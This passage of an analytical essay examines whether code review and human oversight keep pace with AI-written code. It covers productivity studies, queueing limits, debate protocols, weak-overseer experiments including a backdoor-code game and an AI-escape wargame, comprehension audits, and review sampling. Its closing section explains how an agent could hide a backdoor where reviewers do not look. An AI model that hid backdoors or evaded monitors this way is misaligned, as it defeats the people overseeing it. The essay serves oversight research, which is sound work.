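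That pattern fits the view that unchecked growth makes later work harder. However, the study covers tools from 2024 and early 2025, which left much more of the work to people than current agents do, so its results may not apply to current agents. Complexity scores and warnings are only indirect signs of checking effort, since nobody recorded how long the developers spent on checking.

Companies now run agent-written systems for much longer than two weeks. AAIF describes Grace, a platform at the American company A Place for Mom. Agents have built it from the first commit, and it has been in use since November 2025. In ten months, the team produced 3,478 pull requests and merged 2,822 after several agents checked each change in ten stages. The account comes from an article that promotes a conference, and it omits the size of the code, the number of failures and the hours people spent on review.

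It does describe a problem that counts of turns, tokens or test runs would miss. An engineer at the company can now ship in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand the result well enough to repair it when it fails at night. Austin Brown, the company's principal engineer, calls this "comprehension debt". Automatic checks can show that a change works without anyone learning how it works, so this debt can grow with every merged change.

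## Code review and the productivity gains claimed for AI

Code review is one way for a team to keep understanding its software. Someone other than the author reads a pull request, comments on it and decides whether to merge it. Most claims about AI and productivity are based on counts of what programmers produce before review, such as lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests. If agents help a team write three times as many changes and each one still needs a human reader, the team needs three times as much reviewing, even if each review takes no longer than before. Counts of code can't show whether the team did that reviewing, put it off or skipped it.

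### Early trials of single tasks

Between February and June 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

That result is out of date because the tools have changed so much. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones in 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected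 AI to shorten substantially.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the gain. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others refused to take part. One developer avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept such work. Some developers ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

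Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, including how many tests they wrote, so work in the two conditions may not have reached the same level of assurance. A trial that assigns AI task by task also can't show how a team's reviewers are affected when all of its authors speed up together.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with records of which AI tools they used between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

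| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180%, but projects rose only 50% and releases 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases to human work later in the process, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products.

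Review can't account for all of the drop, though. The multiple had already fallen from 17.3 to 2.5 when developers opened pull requests, before colleagues reviewed them, perhaps because agents write more lines for the same change. The number of projects measures how widely a developer works, which has little to do with review. A release can also contain any number of changes, so a team that publishes a new version every month could double what goes into each one without increasing its number of releases. The 30% figure could therefore understate the gain in features.

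Demirer and colleagues also looked for signs that people used the additional software. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen on the Apple App Store, the Chrome Web Store and, less sharply, the Google Play Store, but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, where much of the gain could be.

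### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The 246 developers who were active in both periods also more than doubled their output, so the rise didn't come from hiring people who work faster.

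Output barely changed when the officer announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as that developer used it more. To estimate how much of the doubling came from AI, He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted the tools with coworkers in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole company at once. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone together in early 2026, and it is unclear from the data whether better models caused it. AI therefore multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.1. Methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave smaller and less certain estimates, partly because so few non-users were left.

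The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, even though a target for pull requests encourages developers to split their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than routine maintenance. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These results are good evidence that developers did more work, but nobody measured how useful the added code was, and the longer pull requests could partly reflect wordier code.

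The gain also came with higher spending on Claude Code, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. One would expect this gap if changes are harder to make safely in a codebase that has accumulated many interactions. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, and He and colleagues don't report the size of any repository, so the gap can't be turned into a scaling exponent.

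### How the company kept up with review

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by changing how it reviewed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
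| A human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The percentages don't show how much the absolute numbers changed. For every 100 pull requests the company handled before, it later handled 310. People left written comments on about 39 of the original 100 and on 65 of the 310. They approved about 50 without comment before and 155 afterwards. The number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

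Reviewers did more in total but far less for each change. The number of commented reviews grew as the number of changes to the power 0.45, and most of this apparent saving from scale came from checks the company stopped doing. To comment on 39% of the larger volume, reviewers would have had to comment on 121 pull requests in every 310, almost twice as many as they did. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

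A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, and AI reviewers may have caught much of what people would have caught. He and colleagues looked for signs of damage and found none. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. The author of an AI-written change was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of merging it than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these authors seem to have been busier in general.

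This is fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence on whether assurance stayed the same. Teams undo changes when something breaks visibly and soon, and the records don't include incidents, slow-growing complexity or faults nobody has found. The company also chose which pull requests to label as AI-written, so the comparison may favour safer changes. Catalini and colleagues' warning about cheap AI verifiers applies here, because a company can record more checking without knowing what that checking catches.

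### Why delay can triple when work rises by a third

The company had a period of long delays as the number of pull requests outgrew its capacity to review them. In 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests began taking at least 66 hours from start to finish. Among those that received a written human comment, the figure rose from about 63 hours to about 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

Delays like these can appear when no review takes more effort than before. Suppose one reviewer handles requests in the order they arrive, an average review takes an hour, and the reviewer is busy for a fraction *u* of the time. Requests arrive at random, so they sometimes bunch together. If *T* is the average number of hours from submission to approval, then the number of requests waiting or under review is on average *uT*, because *u* requests arrive each hour and each stays for *T* hours. A new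 request has to wait for all of those and then needs an hour of its own:

*T* = 1 + *uT*, which gives *T* = 1/(1 − *u*)

| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Requests in a 40-hour week | Reviewer's time per request | Average time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 70% | 28 | 1 hour | 3.3 hours |
| 90% | 36 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| 95% | 38 | 1 hour | 20 hours |

When the reviewer goes from 70% to 90% busy, the work rises by 29% and the time to approval triples. A reviewer can't use an idle hour on Monday to handle three requests that arrive together on Tuesday, and a busy reviewer has few spare hours to clear the backlog. At 100%, the queue tends to grow for as long as the load lasts. If a reviewer's load doubles, as it did at this company, they can keep up without changing how they review only if they were busy less than half the time before.

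The formula assumes that review times vary so much that a review already in progress has, on average, another hour to run. If every review took exactly an hour, the time to approval would rise from 2.2 hours to 5.5, a factor of about 2.5 instead of three.

This is congestion, which differs from superlinear effort, where each change takes more hours to check because the system is larger. Congestion eases when a team adds reviewers in proportion to the work. Large teams have an advantage, because one person can take a request while another is busy. Two reviewers who share a queue and are each 90% busy approve a request in 5.3 hours on average, compared with 10 hours for one equally busy reviewer working alone. But if effort per change rises with the size of the system, a team that adds people only in proportion to the number of changes will keep falling further behind.

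A long review queue can result from more requests or from more effort per request. If a reviewer who handles 28 requests a week needs an hour and a quarter for each instead of an hour, they go from 70% to 87.5% busy, and the time to approval rises from 3.3 hours to 10. Telling the two causes apart requires measuring the hours that reviewers spend on each change.

### More waiting or more work

He et al. compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. He et al. interpret the delay as the result of authors speeding up while reviewers did not. But a shared review queue would delay all of that month's changes equally. The difference suggests that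 reviewers either gave AI-written changes lower priority or found them somewhat harder to judge, and the additional comments fit the second explanation.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers far more companies. It uses records of coding, project tracking and calendars to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The results have changed as the data grew. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the records, described a preliminary version covering 500 companies, with faster coding but no significant increase in features shipped. Chen and Stratton revised the paper on 14 November 2026. The November figures here come from a summary of that revision in the software writer Chris Woodruff's blog post *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

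| Effect of adopting AI agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | 30% more | 44% more |
| Pull requests | 23% more | 35.7% more |
| Finished tasks | No clear change, and at most 12% more | 13.7% more, on the border of significance |

A finished task here is an item that a team has marked as resolved in its project tracker, which normally means the code is in use. The newer estimate is above the top of the August version's range. The increase could come from the five extra months of data, if agents improved or firms learned to use them, but the set of firms also changed.

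According to Woodruff, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56.1% in the November version. Requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to begin, and the review took 58.5% longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour firms put into coding fell by 22.7%, while the labour they put into review rose by 43.4%.

Pull requests rose by 35.7% and review labour by 43.4%, so reviewers spent roughly 6% more labour on each request. If every review had taken 58.5% more of a reviewer's time, total review labour would have more than doubled. Most of the added delay therefore looks like waiting, which can continue after a review begins, for example while a reviewer turns to other work or an author prepares an answer. Reviewers did write 38.6% more comments per change, so the work on each may have grown by more than 6%, and the two sets of figures may define review differently.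 Still, review effort seems to have grown nearly in proportion to the number of changes, rather than much faster.

Review labour rose by 26% when measured per finished task instead of per pull request, because more of the submitted code needed revision or never became part of a finished task. This increase came from a change in tools, not from growth in the software. Chen and Stratton, like He and colleagues, compare periods and firms, and neither team tracked how review effort changed as a particular codebase grew.

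Unlike the company with the mandate, the typical firm in this sample also moved people from coding to review, and its reviews drew more comments. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written that most teams were approving AI-written code without really reading it, but he withdrew the claim days later, after reading the paper. He also cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more careful than most, and that counts of bug reports leave out failures in service.

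### The limit that review sets on the total gain

Even if review never becomes harder, it limits how much a team can gain from faster coding. Computer designers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a machine speeds up when only one part of it gets faster, and the same formula applies to a team:

overall gain = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original work that speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a change takes ten hours of people's time: six to write it, two to review it and two to plan and release it.

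| What gets faster | Hours per change | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1.0 times |
| Writing, ten times faster | 4.6 | 2.2 times |
| Writing takes no time at all | 4 | 2.5 times |
| Writing ten times faster and review twice as fast | 3.6 | 2.8 times |
| Everything except review takes no time at all | 2 | 5.0 times |

If review time stays the same, the productivity gain cannexceed fivefold, however much agents improve. Once agents have made writing code ten times faster, halving the review time would add more to the gain than making the writing instantaneous.

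A team gets these gains only if it moves people into review. Suppose it has 4,000 hours a week, enough for 400 changes, and 800 of those hours go to review. If writing becomes ten times faster, the same 4,000 hours are enough for about 870 changes, but those need about 1,740 hours of review. If the team keeps spending only 800 hours on review, it can properly review only 400 changes, so it must either merge fewer than it writes or review each one less thoroughly.

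Congestion doesn't alter this limit, because a change waiting in a queue takes up nobody's time, but superlinear effort lowers it. If review effort per change grows as system size to the power 0.2, a system ten times larger needs 3.2 hours of review per change instead of two. Instant coding would then improve output by at most 2.2 times, down from 2.5, and the limit would keep falling as the system grew.

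Demirer and colleagues estimate something stricter than Amdahl's law. They treat each stage of production as a combination of what arrives from the previous stage and the human effort at this one. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. It is zero for left and right shoes, since a second left shoe is no use to somebody who lacks a right one. Their estimate for software is 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight, that corresponds to

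output = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

where *X* is the incoming work and *H* the human effort, each measured relative to its starting level. Doubling *X* while *H* stays the same raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of incoming work raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law has the same form with an elasticity of 0.5, and with equal weights it would allow output to double. The equal weights are only for illustration, and Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity to match how the effects shrink from stage to stage, including the shrinkage that review may not have caused. So 0.25 could be too low.

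The limit that review places on output can also move. Woodruff reports a simulation from Chen and Stratton's revision in which software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review keeps improving at its present rate. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Five-year projections from this kind of model are very uncertain, but the gap between the two results shows how much output depends on whether machines can share the reviewing.

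### Whether AI can speed up review

According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's sample had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the survey.

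*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company where AI tools are widely available, and a later survey of 2,590. Developers who used AI for review reported better and faster reviews, but they found it no easier than others to keep up with the number of pull requests. The people with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to adopt the tools, which could hide a benefit. About 9% of those invited to take the survey responded, so developers with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

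The survey also suggests that the focus of review is changing. Of the developers who compared their work with the time before AI, 71% said they now concentrate more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. AI tools remove many small faults before a person looks at the code. However, 56% said they spend more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem, and 15% disagreed. An AI reviewer that catches faults in the code saves little of that work, because the work requires knowing what the team wanted.

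Respondents found it most helpful when their organisation gave review more time and support, and when authors and tools did more of the checking before a colleague saw the change. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors put their changes through AI review before submitting them. This moves some of the checking to the person who started the change and reduces the review backlog, because a better-prepared change needs fewer comments and less rework. At Google, automatic tests already do some of this early checking.

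Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer's team thinks AI will be able to relieve the human bottlenecks as it improves. Earlier gains support that view. Agents that work alongside a developer raised releases by 20%, twice the effect of autocomplete, partly by taking on whole pull requests instead of single lines.

For now, the supply of reviewers depends on knowledge of the code as well as hours. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. A firm can't quickly hire such people, and a shared queue loses its advantage if only one person understands the part of the system that changed. People gain some of that knowledge by writing code and reading other people's, and they now write less. Half of the developers Newman and colleagues asked said review had become less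 valuable for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. If reviewers also approve more changes without studying them, as at the company with the mandate, a team could have enough hours for review but too few people who know the code well enough to do it.

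## What this means for human oversight of AI systems

People who supervise AI systems face two problems that need different remedies. Some work is too hard for them to judge however long they look, such as a proof in a branch of mathematics they never studied. Other work is easy to judge piece by piece, but there is too much of it to read, such as ten thousand ordinary pull requests a week. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for both. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 2016 definition about making good use of limited human oversight and a 2022 one about supervising systems that may outperform people.

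When AI systems produce a large volume of work, oversight depends on how fast the human hours needed to check it grow with output, and even proportional growth can be too fast. More hours don't help when the work itself is hard to check. Oversight then depends on how much human judgment a single claim needs as the computation behind it grows, and on how far an AI system can outgrow whoever oversees it. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

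### Splitting one large claim

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed overseeing AI on difficult tasks by training two systems to argue against each other before a human judge, who only has to decide which of them is right. They showed that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE this way, provided that both debaters have unlimited computing power. PSPACE includes the problem of checking several agents composed into one system, for which all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. The result is theoretical, and their only experiment was a basic one with images of handwritten digits.

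The saving comes from splitting a claim repeatedly. Suppose the online shop's stock agent starts the day with 5,000 items, handles 1,024 orders and reports that 3,117 items remain. One AI system, Alice, defends the figure and another, Bob, disputes it. Alice has to state how many items were left after order 512, and she says 4,050. If the final figure is wrong, there must be a mistake in either the first 512 orders or the last 512. Bob picks the half he disputes, Alice states the stock at its midpoint, and they repeat this until, after ten splits, a single order is left for the judge to read. Alice says that order took the stock from 4,281 to 4,279, and Bob says the customer bought three items, not two.

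If Alice's report is correct, she can give the true figure at every midpoint, and Bob will end at an order she described correctly whichever halves he picks. A day with a million orders would take 20 splits, but the judge would still read only one order.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue over a large pull request. Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces the function step by step, Bob disputes a single call to a library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version without reading the pull request.

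### Human judgments that don't grow with the work

Unlimited computing power is a strong assumption, and an honest debater might need it to refute a clever liar. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In one version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names the step he thinks is wrong, and a person judges only that step. The number of human judgments is the same for a thousand steps as for a billion. Liang's straight line, by contrast, depends on the assumption that people must inspect at least a fixed share of the output.

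The saving is per claim, so ten times as many pull requests would still mean ten times as many debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by using human judgments only to train the debaters. After training, the debates run without people, and users accept one debater's answer unless the other points out a flaw.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts every bit the judge reads instead of the number of human judgments. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge can check a computation of *s* elementary operations by reading at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. That is 23 bits for about a million operations and 33 for about a billion. Nearly all of these bits give the location of the disputed operation, so the bit count grows slowly with *s* while the number of human judgments stays constant.

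A constant can still be large, especially when people disagree. In the 2023 paper's example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study she considers flawed. She estimates that three-quarters of people would agree with her about the flaw. If Bob objects, human raters vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to three-quarters. How close depends on *K*, a measure of how much small shifts in people's judgments could change the final answer. If *K* is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million votes on the disputed step. The constants were chosen to make a proof work, so a practical version would presumably need far fewer. But the votes grow with the square of *K*, so if *K* rises as fast as the square root of the number of steps, the votes rise as fast as the number of steps and debate saves no human effort.

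Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and they leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions. Alice must also be able to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, given enough time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the hardest mathematics problems they solve this way now take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6.

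### Errors that neither side can find

In the stock example, Bob knows which half to dispute because he can work out the true stock after order 512. Debaters can't always locate an error this way. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people, including many on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

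Factoring gives a simple example. A standard test can quickly show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that quickly on an ordinary computer if the number is large enough. If he picks a range anyway, Alice can divide it into ten smaller ones.

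The only option left is to check steps at random. If an argument has 1,024 steps and one flaw, someone who reads ten random steps has about a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to read 512 for an even chance. Human effort therefore grows in proportion to the length of the argument again. Carlini avoided this problem when he searched for faulty files in the compiler, because he could test any group of files by having GCC compile the rest.

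An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In both cases, one debater says a long argument probably has no serious flaw, and the other says it probably does but can't point to one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws.

The doubly-efficient protocols avoid the problem by making Alice write everything out. For a pull request, she would have to document answers to every plausible objection in advance. This isn't always possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning may be short even when a version that a person could check is too long to produce.

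In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice splits her claim into parts, Bob estimates the probability that each part is true, and Alice must pick one part and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. For the ten ranges, Bob can give each a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one, where Bob is off by ten percentage points. After three splits there are 1,000 small ranges, and he is off by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Because Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, she gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

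The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some true arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 smallest parts that must all be true, and Bob gives each a 0.1% chance of being false. If the doubts are independent, the argument has only a 37% chance of being right, yet Alice can't show that any one of his figures is far off. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts make little difference to the conclusion. For example, the claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority.

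This is a serious restriction for software, where one wrong function can break a program. Alice would need many overlapping tests so that the case for her code didn't depend on any single one. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true, which is safe but not useful. Bob's computation grows very fast with the number of parts in each split, by a factor of 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong, and three members of the team found and corrected the error.

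These results are theoretical, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### When the overseer is weaker

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker language models oversee stronger ones. They had models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games out of eleven. They compared each model's skill in a role with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight succeeds when the overseer's general ability is 400 points below the opponent's.

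| Game | The overseer's task | Whose skill rises with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the killer among them by talking | Both, the overseers' faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which debater is right | The judge's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | A reviewer spots a program altered to fail on one chosen input | Both, the attacker's faster | 10.0% |
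| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated company | The monitor's | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses is right half the time, so debate's 51.7% is close to no oversight, even though it is much higher than the rates for the other games. All four rates fall further as the gap widens. In the code game, stronger attackers were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

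Engels and colleagues calculated these percentages from lines fitted to their results. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so no two models were 400 points apart. The models date from April 2025 or earlier, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well current models oversee one another. The slopes of the lines may be more informative, because they give a reason to choose tasks where greater ability helps the overseer more than the opponent.

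The estimates already allow for chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check has to succeed. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds with probability

(1 + 10^((*gap*/*n* − *advantage*)/400))^(−*n*)

where *gap* is how far the final system is ahead of the first overseer, and *advantage* is how many points the game favours an overseer over an equally able opponent. For a gap of 1,000 points, the formula gives:

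| Checks in the chain | Success with a 600-point advantage | Success with no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 58% | Under 0.01% |

A chain can therefore turn a nearly hopeless task into one that usually succeeds, but only if the game favours the overseer. Adding too many checks lowers the chance of success again, because each check can fail. People might need to vouch only for the first model, however long the chain is, so their effort need not grow. But oversight still fails 38% of the time in the best case in the table. The formula also treats the checks as independent, which may be too optimistic if the models tend to miss the same problems.

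### Nearly three times the code for similar amounts of comment

AI companies already have more work than their staff can read. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote a warning from Anthropic that if its staff can't keep up with Claude, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, says that staff now have to ask a second model to read the first one's output. These remarks show what some employees have noticed, but they don't measure how much review has declined.

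Bodkin and colleagues studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. The typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, the same share as before. For 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, mostly with automated tools, the share reviewed by humans fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects active throughout.

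Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines of code fell to 36% of the early 2024 rate on AI-written changes and 46% on other changes. Because the amount of code nearly tripled, this suggests that the total number of comments stayed about the same or rose by up to 30%. The estimate is rough because it combines a median for contributors with a rate for all changes. It is consistent with the finding at the company that set out to double its output, where the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month.

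Comments per line are only an indirect sign of attention. AI-written code may contain more lines that need no comment, and automated reviewers may now catch what people used to point out. Open-source projects may also differ from the companies' private work, and Bodkin and colleagues found no published measure of human understanding of that work.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. More staff or better tools let a company do more oversight, but they narrow the gap only if the company uses them, and it may decide not to because of the time or money involved.

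### Examining the people who approved the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing a sample of the work by questioning the people responsible for it. An auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it before telling the team about the choice. The team then attends a short-notice meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a doctoral oral exam. Its members explain how the work is designed, why they made particular choices and how the work can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

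At least one person must be able to explain each important part. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can. If the team can't explain an important part, the company pauses any release that depends on it until the team can show that it understands it. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

If auditors choose contributions at random and a share *f* of them would fail, the chance that *k* audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if 25% of contributions would fail, and 90 if 5% would. These numbers are the same for a company with 1,000 contributions per quarter as for one with 100,000.

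The work per audit may still grow. A contribution can include hundreds of pull requests, and if agents make contributions larger, a 90-minute meeting covers less of each. A company that wants the same assurance about each of 20 teams as about the whole company needs 340 audits instead of 17. Auditors also have to be as expert as the people they question, and few such people are available. No company has tried the scheme yet. Even if it works as planned, a pass shows only that somebody understands the work, which may still be incorrect.

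### What a sample can and can't find

Sampling can also measure how much of the work is defective. Suppose about 5% of an agent team's changes are defective, and a manager wants to estimate that share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The sample barely depends on how much the agents produce:

| Changes produced | Changes to review | Chance that the sample includes one particular change |
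|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 314 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 437 | 4% |
| 100,000 | 455 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 456 | 0.05% |

At an hour per change, the manager needs 456 hours to review a sample from a million changes, instead of a million hours to review them all. The human effort needed to learn whether the process is good enough hardly grows with the number of changes, but the number of defects still does. At a rate of 5%, a million changes contain about 50,000 bad ones, and the sample finds about 23 of them. Somebody or something else has to find and fix the rest.

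Rare defects are harder to detect. If one change in 10,000 could cause a disaster, a sample of 456 changes has less than a 5% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 reviews, more than most teams could do.

Sampling loses its advantage when reviewers are looking for a single planted defect, because the number of changes they must read grows in proportion to the number the agent makes. If an agent hides one backdoor among a million changes, reviewers must read 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of reading the one that contains it, and even then they may not recognise it. Reviewers can improve their chances by concentrating on risky code, such as code that handles passwords or payments, but an agent that knows how they choose can put the backdoor somewhere else.

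Finding such a defect means searching everything, which only machines can do at this scale. A second model could read all million changes and, like Bob in a debate, point people to the few places that may contain a fault. People would then have little to read, but this would work only if the second model could find a flaw that another model had tried to hide.
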